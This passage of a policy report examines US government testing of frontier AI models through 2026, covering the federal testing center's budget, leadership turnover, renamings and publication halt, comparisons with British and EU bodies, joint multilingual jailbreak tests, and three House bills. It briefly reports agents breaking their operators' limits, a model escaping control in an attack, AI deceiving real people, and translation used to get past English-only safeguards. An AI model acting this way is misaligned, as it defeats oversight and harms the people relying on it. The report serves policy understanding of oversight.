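Short tours make sense in a field that changes this fast, because researchers who recently worked at a frontier laboratory know how current models work. But the center loses what they have learned when they leave. Testers who expect to return to industry might also hesitate to criticize a future employer. The government can reduce this problem by keeping staff off tests of companies where they recently worked or plan to work, though in a team of about 20 that could leave few people for each test.

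Security clearances narrow the choice of staff further. An employee generally has to be a US citizen to get one, and the investigation can take months. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens. They can do unclassified work for the center in some circumstances, but they can't check a model's answers about nuclear weapons.

Two bills in Congress are meant to make hiring easier. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in February, would expand federal authority to hire AI experts and require audits of temporary fellows, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The BRIDGE AI Act would create a pilot program at CISA to bring in specialists from national laboratories, universities and private companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI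 Cyberthreats*.

### The NSA and CISA

The public can't judge whether the NSA has enough people for the work that Executive Order 14409 gives it, because the agency's budget is secret and it hasn't said how many of its staff test models. The NSA almost certainly has more money, computing power and hackers with security clearances than the center does. But those hackers have other work, including spying on foreign governments, and breaking into networks takes different skills from measuring what a language model can do.

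MeriTalk reports that CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer staff in spring 2026 than in January 2025, and that the administration proposed cutting another $707 million from its budget. That is roughly a quarter of what CISA received for 2026.

In November, Senate appropriators instead proposed increasing CISA's budget to about $2.68 billion, $77 million more than in 2026, including over $60 million to fill critical positions. At least $5 million would pay for security tests that use AI, according to MeriTalk. That money is for defending civilian agencies, and the center and the NSA would still be responsible for testing the AI models.

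### Why UK AISI has more influence

UK AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in 2023 with £100 million. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, like the US center, cannot regulate. It depends on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models.

Even so, UK AISI seems to have more influence over developers than the center does. Transformer points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the center. This doesn't prove that the center found nothing, because developers choose what to publish and some of the center's work is classified, but it is consistent with the difference in resources.

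UK AISI is also better connected within its government than the US center is. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. The US center apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the June export order took it offline, and the center's director was briefed on the model's abilities. According to Transformer, that work had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers.

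So money can't explain the whole difference. A center with $100 million would produce more and better findings, but officials could ignore those too.

### The international network

Government institutes started coordinating their testing in November 2024, when the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. The members wanted to agree on how to test models and planned joint research on AI-generated content and on assessing the risks of advanced AI.

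In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and UK AISI became its coordinator. The new name left out "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names. It also describes fairly accurately what the members can do together, because they can agree on how to measure without agreeing on which risks are acceptable.

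The United States remained a member, but the center's international aims now have a strong commercial element. In March, NIST (2026) said one of the center's priorities was to "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". The center can still share good methods, but this priority could make other members wonder whether a standard it proposes is the best one or the one that favors American companies.

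The Future of AI Innovation Act would also create a coalition with allies for AI standards and research, which would exclude China unless China met certain trade conditions. The coalition would overlap with the existing network, but a later administration would find it harder to drop an international role written into law.

### What did the joint tests find?

The most useful finding from the first exercise, the three-country pilot on Llama 3.1 in 2024, was that small differences in method, and in how each institute had optimized the model to run on its computers, could change the scores. So if two governments publish different results for the same model, the cause may be differences in test set-up rather than error or political bias.

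Singapore's institute led the second exercise, which tested safeguards in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and ran them on two open-weight models. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. An AI model graded the answers, and people checked the grades.

The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader both varied with the language and the type of harm. The grader's uneven errors make the safeguards harder to measure, because they can create an apparent gap between languages where none exists. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in both English and Telugu. If the grader mistakes 2% of the English refusals and 10% of the Telugu refusals for harmful answers, and makes no other errors, the model will appear to refuse about 93%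 of requests in English and 86% in Telugu. The institutes recommended clearer instructions for human reviewers and translations that fit the local culture, since a literal translation of a request may not be something anyone would ask.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the part on hacking. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, so they reported lessons about methods rather than a ranking of models. With agents, it is harder to tell why a test went wrong. A failed task in Farsi, for example, gets the same score whether the agent reasoned badly in Farsi, the translated task was unclear, or one of the tools accepted only English.

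Nine members took part in the second and third exercises, and the published accounts do not name the United States among them. This matters for monitoring at home as well as abroad, because millions of Americans speak languages other than English. An attacker can also use a translation program to get around a safeguard that works only in English.

### Sharing methods and sharing models

Sharing methods saves a lot of work. If one institute spends five months building a test, nine others can use it and do little more than run it. UK AISI gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, and the US center released its improved hijacking tests. Agreed methods also let institutes check each other's results. Institutes still have to keep some test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

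Sharing an unreleased model is much harder because the model belongs to a company. The developer's agreement with one government doesn't cover the others, and each additional institute increases the risk of a leak. A developer may also worry that some members will share its commercial information with AI companies in their own countries.

US policy has added legal obstacles to sharing the work of testing with allies, who need access to the models to take part. As written, the June export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied even to British government testers, and the unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 may also limit sharing with other governments.

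Classified tests are even harder to share, because a question about weapons design that is too sensitive to show an uncleared American is also too sensitive for most foreign testers. The United States and Britain have long exchanged intelligence and some nuclear information, so they can probably share more with each other than with the rest of the network.

### What can the EU AI Office demand?

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include all frontier models sold in the EU.

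The office can demand documents and information from a developer. If they aren't enough to judge whether the developer is following the law, or if the office is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer then has to give access to the model, which can include its source code. The Commission can require the developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

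Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

Rost's definition of accountability has three conditions. Outsiders must be able to see what the developer does, a competent body must be able to make it explain itself, and someone must be able to impose consequences. The US center and UK AISI can see what developers do when the developers agree to it. They can ask for explanations, but they can't insist on them or punish anyone. The EU AI Office meets all three conditions on paper.

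However, the EU law doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model, so the office might not begin an evaluation until people are already using it. The law is also aimed at models on the EU market, so it probably wouldn't cover a model that OpenAI or Anthropic used only inside its American offices. Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 began with such models. The office also needs people who can run difficult tests, and in 2025 the Commission invited outside organizations to bid for some of that work.

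### Can the US leave the work to others?

There is a reasonable case for letting UK AISI do much of the testing. It already tests the main American models, has far more money, and found the deception of real people that no US agency is known to have anticipated. Two institutes that build nearly identical hacking tests waste some of their effort. The United States could rely on British tests of general hacking ability and spend its small budget on tests that others can't do, such as classified ones.

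But Britain can't guarantee that its institute will keep the access, budget or priorities that make it useful to Americans. The institute's access to American models depends on the companies, which could withdraw it, and on the US government, which briefly made two of those models illegal to share. British officials also choose what to test and whom to tell. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the United States should have the same abilities as the British institute because the leading laboratories are American.

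The EU AI Office is a weaker substitute, though its legal powers could help Americans. If it made a developer fix a dangerous model for European customers, the developer would probably fix the American version too. But the office has no duty to share its evidence with the US government, and it has to protect companies' trade secrets.

Private evaluators have some of the best technical staff, as the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit these evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, and OpenAI restricted the dates that investigators could study. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, says outside organizations also lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The government could solve some of these problems by paying the evaluators itself and giving some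 of their staff security clearances. It would then need enough experts of its own to choose good evaluators and recognize poor work.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. It may prefer one credible tester at home to many abroad, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. The requested increase of about $16 million is small for a government that already relies on these tests. The money would pay for officials who can understand a worrying result and explain it to people with the power to act, a role that allies and contractors can't fill.

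## Has the center survived changes of administration and leadership?

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) has kept most of its budget, testing work and access to models through one change of president and two changes of name. But two directors left between April and July 2026, and in June administration officials told the center to stop publishing reports on the models it tests. No law requires the center to exist, so its position depends heavily on who is in office.

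### How the center began

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which covered the risks and uses of AI, on 30 October 2023. Two days later the Commerce Department announced that it would set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo appointed Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser to Biden, as the institute's first director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, joined that spring as head of AI safety.

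The institute had a broad mandate to develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to help researchers look for both new risks and known harms. Its tests were narrower. The 2024 reports on Claude and o1 covered biology, hacking, software and safeguards, most of which the center still tests.

### Why revoking Biden's order did not abolish the center

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed another order, which told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the new order in somewhat stronger terms, as telling senior officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models.

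The center continued because Biden's order had not created it. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. Biden's gave the Commerce Department and NIST a list of tasks but did not mention an AI safety institute. Raimondo set up the institute using powers the department already had. Congress created NIST by law, and a 2020 law directs it to develop AI standards and a framework for managing AI risks. Congress had also begun to fund the institute. Revoking the order left those powers, laws and funding in place.

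But the revocation took away one of the government's sources of information. Biden's order had used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly, but never finished it. Since the revocation, the center has learned about unreleased American models only from developers that agree to cooperate.

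### What can a Commerce secretary change without Congress?

A Commerce secretary can change almost everything about the center. A reorganization plan from 1950 gave the secretary the functions of nearly all the department's other officers, along with the power to redistribute them. The secretary can therefore:

- rename the center and rewrite its tasks
- appoint or remove its director, who doesn't need Senate confirmation
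- renegotiate or end its agreements with developers
- move its staff to other work
- decide what it publishes.

The secretary works for the president, so in practice the White House can do all of this too.

By law, the secretary can't abolish NIST, drop the duties Congress gave it, or spend its money on something else. Recent spending laws also require the department to notify the appropriations committees 15 days before it uses funds to reorganize or rename an office. The committees can object, but the department doesn't need their approval.

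These limits protect NIST much better than they protect the center. The statement accompanying the 2026 spending law gives the center "up to" $10 million, with no minimum. A secretary who gave notice could probably close the center, return its staff to other parts of NIST and still comply with the law.

### Departures and a new mandate in 2025

Kelly left in early February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The same month, Vice President JD Vance led the US delegation to an AI summit in Paris without the center's technical staff. In March, NIST dismissed about 70 probationary employees, fewer than the roughly 500 suggested in early press reports. The center was especially exposed to such cuts because it was barely a year old and most of its staff were recent hires.

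On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST has since noted on some of the institute's old announcements that Lutnick "re-established" it under the new name. The center kept its place in NIST, its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the TRAINS Taskforce, although "re-established" suggests a new body.

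The center's mandate changed more. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. He told the center to focus on demonstrable security risks, compare American AI with foreign AI, and resist foreign rules that would burden American companies.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave the center more work. The center was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and help agencies prepare for AI incidents. According to a passage of the plan quoted in Khanna (2026), it was also to study how far Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and publish the results "as appropriate". In early 2026 the center agreed to help the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI products that federal agencies might buy.

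Within six months of taking office, the administration that revoked Biden's AI order and removed "safety" from the center's name was relying on the center to carry out the administration's own plan. This probably did more to preserve the center than any legal protection. An office that can test Chinese models is useful to a president who wants to compete with China, whatever he thinks about AI safety.

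### Did the center lose anything important by narrowing its work?

There is a good case for the narrower mandate. The center had about $10 million a year and a small staff, so it could not have tested models well for every possible harm. The government knows things about hacking and weapons that companies don't, and a mistake in either area could kill many people. Both parties also care about these risks. An office that graded chatbots on political bias or misinformation would have been an easy target for whichever party disliked its grades.

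Others argue instead that harms to ordinary people lost the little federal attention they had. The AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration now treats model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy and executive discretion. He thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

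Toh's point is fair as a criticism of the government as a whole, but the center's tests had never covered those subjects in much depth. The FTC and other agencies with legal powers are better placed to protect consumers, if they choose to.

For unforeseen risks, the word "demonstrable" matters more than the loss of the word "safety". Staff whose mandate covers demonstrable risks have little reason to spend months looking for risks that nobody can demonstrate yet. The center has partly escaped this restriction. The October 2026 guidance, which it developed with NSA and CISA, covers agents that break their operators' limits on their own initiative, which many researchers would call an AI safety problem. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that the guidance draws on the center's experience running secure tests of frontier models.

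### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the center got a new director, Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic. The White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Burns would have had a conflict of interest, having recently worked for a company whose models the center tests, but the administration could have dealt with that by keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic.

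Chris Fall replaced him the same month. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall had been an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He had also spent years at the Office of Naval Research. He had experience running government science programs and did not come from a company in conflict with the president, but he lasted only three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July.

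It isn't clear why Fall left. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary. In a letter, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, refers to reports that the White House forced Fall out, but he also writes that Fall resigned and gives no details of any dismissal. The evidence that the White House removed Burns is much stronger.

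NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head of the center as well. Raman had already been considering candidates for the permanent job, and officials said they expected to name someone within weeks. On 8 November, 16 weeks after the department confirmed Fall's resignation, the Associated Press reported that the center still had no permanent leader.

An office with capable staff can keep working under a part-time leader. Christiano was still there in July, and Transformer's sources said that the center was testing models as it always had. But the head of a small testing office has to negotiate with developers, argue for money and object when somebody wants to suppress a result. Raman has to do this while running all of NIST, whose other laboratories compete with the center for the same budget.

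### Who stopped the center from publishing?

The first sign of trouble came in May 2026, when the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website describing the agreements it had just announced with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The removal didn't by itself cancel those agreements, and a spokesperson had told Axios that the older partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

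Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the center to pause its public reports on models while the government put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to unnamed sources cited by the Wall Street Journal. The center could continue testing and share its results inside the government. The instruction became public on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's report.

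The timing is odd because the administration was becoming more worried about AI. Klare sees the June order, and a national security memorandum that followed four days later, as a turn toward caution after a period in which companies had fairly wide freedom. But the order gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA rather than the center. According to the Journal's sources, some officials believed that it assigned work the center was already doing to a new group.

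Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House on 26 June, although the Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August. Budd (2026) argued that published results help outside researchers and discourage businesses from using insecure Chinese models. He asked officials to let the center publish "to the extent possible" and to have it work alongside the NSA. Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask for the reasons behind the halt, the missing web page and the changes of director, and requested answers by 1 September.

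The halt was never complete. The center's report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI came out on 23 July. The two bodies updated that assessment on 12 August, the day before Khanna sent his letter. The October guidance on incidents followed. The GLM-5.2 report cites the developer's stock market value as of 17 July, so someone was still editing it at least nine days after the date on its cover. Officials may have been slow to clear it, or staff may have made late changes.

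Khanna also complained that the center had stopped reporting on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. The 2025 reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 had sections on this, but neither July report does. The May report on DeepSeek V4 covered ability and cost, so the omission seems to have begun before the June instruction. The omission probably doesn't violate the AI Action Plan, because the plan's phrase "as appropriate" leaves the decision to officials.

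Several news organizations, relying on people inside or close to the government, describe an instruction to stop, and the administration hasn't publicly denied it. That is better evidence than the gap since July, which would not prove much by itself because about five months also passed between the tests of Kimi K2 Thinking and the report on DeepSeek V4, when nobody had reported a ban.

Keeping certain results secret makes some sense, since criminals could use a detailed report to choose which model to try. The Journal's sources linked the decision to fears that models such as Claude Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But officials let CAISI publish Mythos Preview's hacking scores in its report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and it is hard to see why the public may read those scores there but not in a report on Mythos itself.

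The other stated reason was that the government needed time to carry out the executive order. Officials finished the order's testing framework on 3 August, and Cairncross lost his job in November. That month, the Associated Press still described the center as having stopped publishing its research.

### A third name and a link to the White House

The center took its present name between 29 September 2026, the date of Trump's order on "super intelligence", and 16 October, when it published the incident guidance. NIST's main web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the day after the order, though it still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

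This renaming seems to have changed only the center's name. Lutnick announced new priorities along with the new name in 2025, but NIST announced no new mandate with the 2026 change. NIST's plans for further guidance suggest that it expects the center to continue. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes several planned documents on AI incidents and a new group of outside specialists on monitoring and containing agents.

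On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff from reprisals. The report doesn't name the office or explain what "informally" means in practice. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

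The Super Intelligence Force is the obvious candidate, but nobody has confirmed this. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the Force answers directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its four leaders come from the intelligence agencies, the FTC, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None comes from NIST or the Commerce Department, so the Force would have a clear use for the center's expertise.

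### Is it good for the center to be close to the White House?

Critics fear that political officials will change or bury findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do this work. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues more broadly that the administration's openness to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI.

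Others think this closeness could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. In June 2026 the center's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to take Claude Fable 5 offline, which Transformer attributes to a struggle among the president's advisers. A tester with direct access to those advisers might have had more influence.

Both sides may overestimate how much the reporting line matters. The center formally answered to NIST and the Commerce Department when the White House removed Burns and officials stopped its reports, so the old arrangement had not protected it. The center also did not need a new arrangement to attract support for its budget. The administration had already asked Congress to more than double the center's funding, and the White House science adviser had told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, as FedScoop reported.

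Britain's experience suggests that an AI institute can be close to political leaders and still be credible. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, yet the institute publishes unflattering findings about leading American models, and it has published an account of its own mistakes during the July tests. Outsiders can therefore judge whether political pressure has distorted its work. They can't do this for the American center because it publishes so little. A secret evaluation that reaches the president may be more useful than a public one he ignores, but outsiders can't tell whether somebody has softened the secret one.

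The administration is encouraging AI companies to evaluate themselves and hire outside evaluators. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asks what role that leaves for government testing, a question that changing the center's name or reporting line does not resolve.

### Six measures of survival

"Survival" can mean several things, and the center's record depends on which one a reader has in mind.

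| Measure | US AI Safety Institute, November 2023 to June 2025 | CAISI, June 2025 to autumn 2026 | CAISSI, since autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal existence | Office in NIST, without its own law | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Money | $10 million a year from 2024 | $10 million a year, plus a two-year loan of $10 million | Probably about the same under stopgap funding |
| Staff | Permanent director for a year, then departures | Burns for four days, Fall for three months, then Raman as acting head | Raman still acting head in November |
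| Mandate | Broad: testing, AI-generated content, new and known harms | Security, foreign models, competition | Unchanged on paper; new guidance on uncontrolled agents |
| Access to models | OpenAI and Anthropic | Five developers, with testing in classified settings | No announced change |
| Publication | Reports on American models | Reports on Chinese models; halt from June 2026, with two exceptions in July | Guidance, but no known report on a model |

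The loan in the table comes from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to government technology. According to Transformer, it brought the center's total funding for 2026 to about $15 million. The loan runs out after two years, so it is a poor way to fund new hires.

The center's clearest improvement has been in its access to models, and its clearest loss has been in publication. The improvement in access came under an administration that had dropped "safety" from the center's name. The two changes may be connected, because a developer has less to fear from a tester that doesn't publish its findings. But UK AISI gets early access to many of the same models and still publishes, so a tester evidently doesn't have to keep its findings secret to get access.

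Rost suggests judging an institution's resilience by whether it weakens gradually under stress or fails all at once. Resilient institutions have backups and no single point of failure. By this standard, the center's testing is fairly resilient because it continued through changes of director, but its publishing is not, because a few officials could stop most of it with one instruction and no other US agency was doing the same work in public.

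### How UK AISI survived the 2024 election

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the UK's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at almost the same time as the American one. Labour kept the institute after winning the general election of 4 July 2024, though it did cut other plans it inherited. In August 2024 it dropped £1.3 billion of promised computing projects, including a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying the Conservatives had not funded them.

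Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before Lutnick renamed the American center. It also announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In both countries, a new government dropped "safety" from the name and moved the work toward security. The British institute has also had an interim director, but it has kept publishing.

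Like the American center, UK AISI had no law of its own to protect it. It survived because both main parties supported it and kept funding it. The British case is less reassuring than it looks because the institute has not yet faced a government hostile to its purpose. The American center faced one in early 2025 and lasted long enough for the new administration to find a use for it.

### How Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment

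The Office of Technology Assessment had the legal protection that both AI institutes lack. Congress created it by law in 1972 to advise members on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it, and the president had no control over it. It produced about 750 studies on subjects from missile defense to health care.

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 and promised to cut spending, starting with Congress's own budget. Critics said the office's studies took too long and that other bodies could do the same work. Its defenders answered that few members had the technical knowledge to judge what lobbyists and agencies told them. In 1995 Congress stopped funding the office, which cost about $20 million a year, and it closed that September.

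Congress never repealed the law, so the office still exists on paper, but it has no staff or money, and later attempts to revive it have failed. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, expanded its own technology assessment team to do some of the same work. By then, 24 years after the closure, the original staff had long since moved on.

An institution can therefore stop operating even though it still exists in law. The office had a statute and a bipartisan board, but it lost the support of the majority that controlled its budget. The center could also face the charge of duplication, now that Executive Order 14409 has given the NSA its own testing role.

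A law would still help with the problems the center has had. It could require a permanent director and regular public reports, so an official who wanted to keep the center quiet would have to break the law or ask Congress to change it. But Congress would have to fund the center every year, and a future majority could let it close by withholding the money, even with the law still in place.

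## Should testing and reporting become mandatory, and who should run them?

Developers can currently decline to take part in testing. Mandatory testing would close this gap, the largest in the present system. Three House bills would assign the testing to different bodies: the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the National Security Agency (NSA) or private auditors. None was known to have passed either chamber by 1 December 2026, and none would do much to find risks that nobody has described yet.

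### What the companies promised

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to:

- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack into other systems
- have an internal team check that these controls work
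- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- give an independent committee of its board the job of reading the reports and making sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers models in training as well as released ones, which matters because the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test. But it lets each company choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement sets up no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish an audit, send it to the government or hold back a model that does badly. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the center, did not sign the accord.

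Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. But the accord itself leaves room for regulation, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This may be the accord's most useful sentence, because the signers would find it awkward to oppose a law that required only what they had already promised.

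### What the Super Intelligence Force is working on

The White House Super Intelligence Force held its first official meeting on 15 October, chaired by Jay Clayton. According to Asianet Newsable, the Force set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability. The president's science council will carry out the Force's risk study under David Sacks, the former AI czar, and consult experts, including Nobel laureates.

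The Force's 120-day period ends on 12 February 2027. As of 1 December 2026, 47 days in, there was no public indication that it had delivered its report or the risk study.

The Force's charter leans toward voluntary measures. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Force will treat industry as mainly responsible for managing risk and look for ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. Officials can extend the Force's term or move its work to a permanent agency. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* adds that the Force will consider steps for Congress. Since the charter raises the question of whether laboratories should have to report breaches, and Clayton has said he is considering such a requirement, the Force seems more likely to recommend mandatory reporting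 than mandatory testing.

Clayton has pointed to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk, according to Hindustan Times. Both can demand records from companies and punish them, so the comparison supports a law more than a voluntary system. In a related criticism, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

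### Three bills compared

| | H.R. 9363 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The center | Private auditors, with licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The NSA |
| Which risks | National and economic security, including hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Foreseeable catastrophes: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Serious hacking; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
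| Which models | Those that developers submit, and others the center can obtain | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if the developer is large enough | "Covered" foundation models, under Commerce Department rules |
| Can the government block release? | No | Ordinarily the developer decides, under its own published plan | Yes, unless the review runs past its deadline |
| Status, December 2026 | House Science Committee approved it in June; no floor vote reported | In committee; one sponsor is rewriting it | In committee |

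#### H.R. 9363: a law for the center

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would write the center into law under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously, Roll Call reports.

The bill would fix some of the weaknesses seen in the center's history. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would give the Commerce Department three months to appoint a director. The director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The department could also hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules.

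Testing would remain voluntary, and the director would be allowed but not required to publish results. The three-month deadline runs from the day the bill becomes law, so it might not apply to later vacancies like the one in 2026. The whole section of the bill would expire after five years.

The bill's confidentiality rule could make companies more candid. Nobody could publish information a company gave the center unless the company consented, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. The Commerce Department would have trouble using it to justify an order like the one that took Claude Fable 5 offline. But the restriction would apply even if the information revealed a serious danger. The bill also doesn't make clear whether the results of the center's own tests count as information from the company. If they do, a developer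 could block publication of a bad result.

The bill comes closest of the three to requiring the government to look ahead. The commerce secretary would have to report to Congress every year on new abilities that AI systems have or might plausibly gain and that could affect national or economic security. The bill wouldn't require any particular method of searching for these abilities, but a center that had to write such a report would have a reason to look for them.

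#### The FRONTIER Act: private auditors under a Commerce official

The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. It would set two levels of duty, based on a developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. It would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the plan. A company could pass this audit by following a weak plan.

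A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether its plan and safeguards are good enough. The under secretary would license these organizations and could revoke a license if, for example, new technology made an organization's methods obsolete.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report serious incidents and the risks of using their models internally. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day. Loss of control over a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would have been much more likely to qualify than under California's law.

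The hardest part for a verifier would be deciding what is good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $20 billion, and its worst plausible misuse would kill a million people. If each life counts as $10 million, which is roughly the figure US agencies use, the loss would be $10 trillion. The model would pass if the probability of the disaster was below

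$20 billion / $10 trillion = 0.2%,

or 1 in 500. The verifier would have to tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 200, and no test described so far can do that. In practice, verifiers would probably judge whether a company had taken sensible precautions, which is useful but less exact than the bill implies.

The definition of catastrophic risk also covers only "foreseeable" risks, so a developer could reasonably leave out of its plan anything that nobody had thought of. The thresholds create a second gap, because the under secretary could raise them but not lower them. If a small company learned to build a dangerous model for $500 million, the law would not cover the company until Congress amended it.

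The bill may soon change substantially. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). In November, Politico reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. According to Lau and colleagues' summary of that report, the new version would require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. That work happens inside laboratories, where outsiders currently see the least.

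#### The American AI Security Act: NSA review before release

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It's the only one of the three that would routinely let the government hold up a release.

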